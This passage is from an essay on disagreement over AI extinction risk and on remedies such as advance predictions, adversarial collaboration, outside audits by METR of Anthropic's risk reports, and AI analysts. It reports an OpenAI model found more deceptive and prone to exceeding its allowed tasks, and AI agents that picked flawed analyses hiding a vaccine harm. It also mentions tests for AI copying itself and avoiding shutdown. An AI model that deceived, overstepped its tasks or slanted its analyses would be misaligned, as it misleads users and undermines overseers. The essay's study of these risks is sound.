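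The two groups had similar views of the distant future. Both gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group saw a 40% chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that cleverer species have often wiped out less clever ones. Testing a present-day AI model provides little evidence about which starting point is better.

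The superforecasters row in the table raises the possibility that people respond to their peers, which could help or hinder convergence. If so, a few respected sceptics who changed their minds could bring many others with them. Rosenberg and colleagues think people respond this way mainly because they expect trusted peers to have good reasons for changing their minds. The cause could also be identity-protective cognition, in which case members of each group might all wait for someone else to change their mind first.

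The project can't show how a typical AI researcher would respond, because it had only 22 participants and the organisers chose them partly because they disagreed. But it shows that a very large gap between estimates can remain almost unchanged even when people have time, goodwill and a good understanding of the other side.

### An evening at Harvard

A shorter event changed estimates more, at least among people new to the subject. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for about 35 minutes before taking questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose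 from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much people already knew about the arguments | Number of people | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, groups with different levels of knowledge had similar estimates when they arrived, but after the same hour of argument, the people who knew least were the most worried. This gap could have arisen without bias, because experts had probably taken most of the arguments into account years earlier, whereas newcomers were hearing them for the first time. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the apparent fall in the experts' estimates means little.

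Some newcomers may have been swayed by a persuasive speaker who had no opponent, or felt they ought to report more worry after a talk about extinction. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study themselves. Still, the study suggests that arguments can change the views of people who hadn't heard them before, which is a reason to expect some convergence among the public even if experts don't change their estimates.

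### Where a company and its reviewers agreed

The case for convergence is stronger when the question is about particular AI models over the next few months. Anthropic publishes reports on the dangers of its own models, and METR reviews them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". In a May 2026 review of a later report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its "very low" rating for the danger of AI automating AI research. METR said it expected the company to update the public version of the report.

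By August, Anthropic was rating the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says METR's best guess was that this rating was right. The two organizations reached the same conclusion even though Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and METR is a nonprofit that exists to look for danger.

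Anthropic and METR reached this conclusion for somewhat different reasons. Anthropic's argument combined several claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. METR agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

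This difference will matter more as models improve. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could cause a catastrophe and a 5% chance that it would if it could. A reviewer puts the same chances at 2% and 50%. Both arrive at a risk of 1%. If both are certain that the next model could cause a catastrophe, the company's estimate rises to 5% and the reviewer's to 50%, although each has changed only their estimate of the model's abilities.

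A disagreement of this kind may already be emerging. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that the risk had been low in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI, for example, has acted on results it can't have wanted. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do. Financial stakes evidently didn't stop the company from recognising a bad result, though it may also have feared lawsuits or a scandal. The result was probably harder to explain away because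 OpenAI had a standard to compare it with.

Both cases concern what a model can do or has done, which people can observe. OpenAI's decision doesn't show whether anyone there raised their estimate of extinction risk, and a sceptic could take it as proof that companies catch such faults in time.

### What each remedy could remove

Since people disagree for several reasons, no single remedy will work on all of them.

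| Remedy | What it could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions agreed in advance | Freedom to reinterpret unwelcome results | Disagreement about distant events |
| Adversarial collaboration | Ignorance of the other side's arguments, and confusion over definitions | Different priors |
| Outside auditors without shares | A direct financial stake in the verdict | Friendships, a shared outlook and company secrecy |
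| AI analysts | The analyst's own salary and career as motives | The AI model's priors, and distrust of whoever built it |

With *predictions agreed in advance*, each side would write down, before a test, how often it thinks safe and unsafe systems would pass. Those figures and the test result would then give each side's likelihood ratio. Someone who had rated the test as good couldn't dismiss it as flawed after a system failed it without contradicting that rating. If the two sides wrote down different figures, they would at least know what to investigate next.

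Forecasts of near events have a weaker record of settling arguments about distant ones. In a 2022 tournament that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Both groups expected it too late, but the experts were closer, which is a reason to give their forecasts of AI progress more weight. It is only a small reason to accept their estimates of extinction, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control. In the early rounds of the monthly panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since then, experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar predictions, with experts expecting faster progress where the two differed. People can evidently agree about the next few years and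 still disagree widely about the rest of the century.

Adversarial collaboration has had modest results in other fields too. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought it produced better research. These figures probably overstate the method's success, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Tetlock was also one of the researchers behind the AI project and has long promoted the method.

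Outside auditors deal with the financial stake most directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has begun to get the access that Amodei proposed for evaluators who hold no shares. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, so differences between its findings about them are less likely to come from differences between assessors.

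People who own no shares in AI companies can still have stakes that bias them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. It isn't obvious which way these identity and professional stakes would bias METR's staff, who might go easy on their friends or share their friends' fears.

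Secrecy is the other weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where a second opinion would be most useful. This falls well short of what Cotra hopes for, though she accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable.

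### Asking an AI to judge

An AI analyst has no financial stake in its conclusions, but its expectations can still affect them. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents invented data and changed only the labels. In a medical task, the agents had 20,000 health records in which an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang labeled the exposure alcohol in some runs and Covid vaccination in others. Three of the four agents usually concluded that alcohol caused cancer but usually failed to conclude that vaccination did.

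The agents could hide the harm by wrongly adjusting for events after the exposure, such as follow-up visits. Claude Opus 4.8 chose this flawed analysis in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs. Yang then built data with no real harm, in which the same mistake made harm appear. With these data, GLM-5.2 chose the flawed analysis in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs, although it had chosen it more often for vaccines with the original data. A fixed belief about the right method for each subject can't easily explain that reversal.

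Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. By Kahan's definition it is closer to confirmation bias, since the agents had nothing to gain from either answer. Either way, the practical problem is that a company and its critics could each pick a model whose priors suited them.

More specific instructions may reduce this bias. When Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, the gap between its conclusions about alcohol and vaccines fell from 88 percentage points to 54. GPT-5.6 Sol showed little bias to begin with, apparently because it often applied a fixed rule regardless of the results. Human analysts might also benefit from following fixed rules, which is another reason to agree on methods before anyone sees the data.

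AI may be more useful as an adviser than as a judge. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on earlier work in which a conversation with an AI, tailored to a person's own reasons, substantially and lastingly weakened belief in conspiracy theories, although people often assume that evidence can't change such beliefs because believers want to hold them. Conspiracy theories are easier to correct than estimates of AI risk, though, because most of the relevant facts are already known. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) tests an approach better suited to open disputes, in which two AI advisers argue opposite sides in front of people who have mainstream or sceptical beliefs about Covid and climate change.

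### Agreements between rival states

None of these remedies would change anyone's risk tolerance, so two governments could agree on the risk and still disagree about whether to go ahead. They could also agree to stop despite very different estimates. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity were both "too damn high", and so called for the same policies.

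Rival states have an extra reason to discount each other's evidence, because one may gain if the other slows down. Suppose a government expects its rival to report danger 80% of the time if the danger is real and 70% of the time if it isn't. A report of danger then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, enough to raise the government's estimate from 10% to 11%. Now suppose the government runs the test itself, and believes that 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones would fail. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the estimate from 10% to 47%. Tests that both sides can run can therefore change estimates far more than published results can, even if every published result is honest.

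Governments could also make use of their disagreement. Without first settling who is right, two governments might promise now to pause development if an agreed test ever shows that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. In 2023, the typical sceptic in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at 1%, while the typical concerned participant put it at 25%. If a pause would cost each country $1 trillion, a government that shared the sceptics' view would expect the promise to cost it $10 billion, while a worried government would get the protection it wanted.

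The promise would be hardest to keep when it mattered. A government that wanted to continue could say the test was faulty or the result was a technicality, and might sincerely believe it. The two sides would therefore need to agree in advance on the test, what result counts as a failure, and who decides. They would also have to let each other's inspectors near their most advanced systems, and the inspectors might learn how to build them. Anthropic gave the same reason for withholding evidence from its commercial rivals, and a government would probably be even more reluctant to share such secrets with a military rival.
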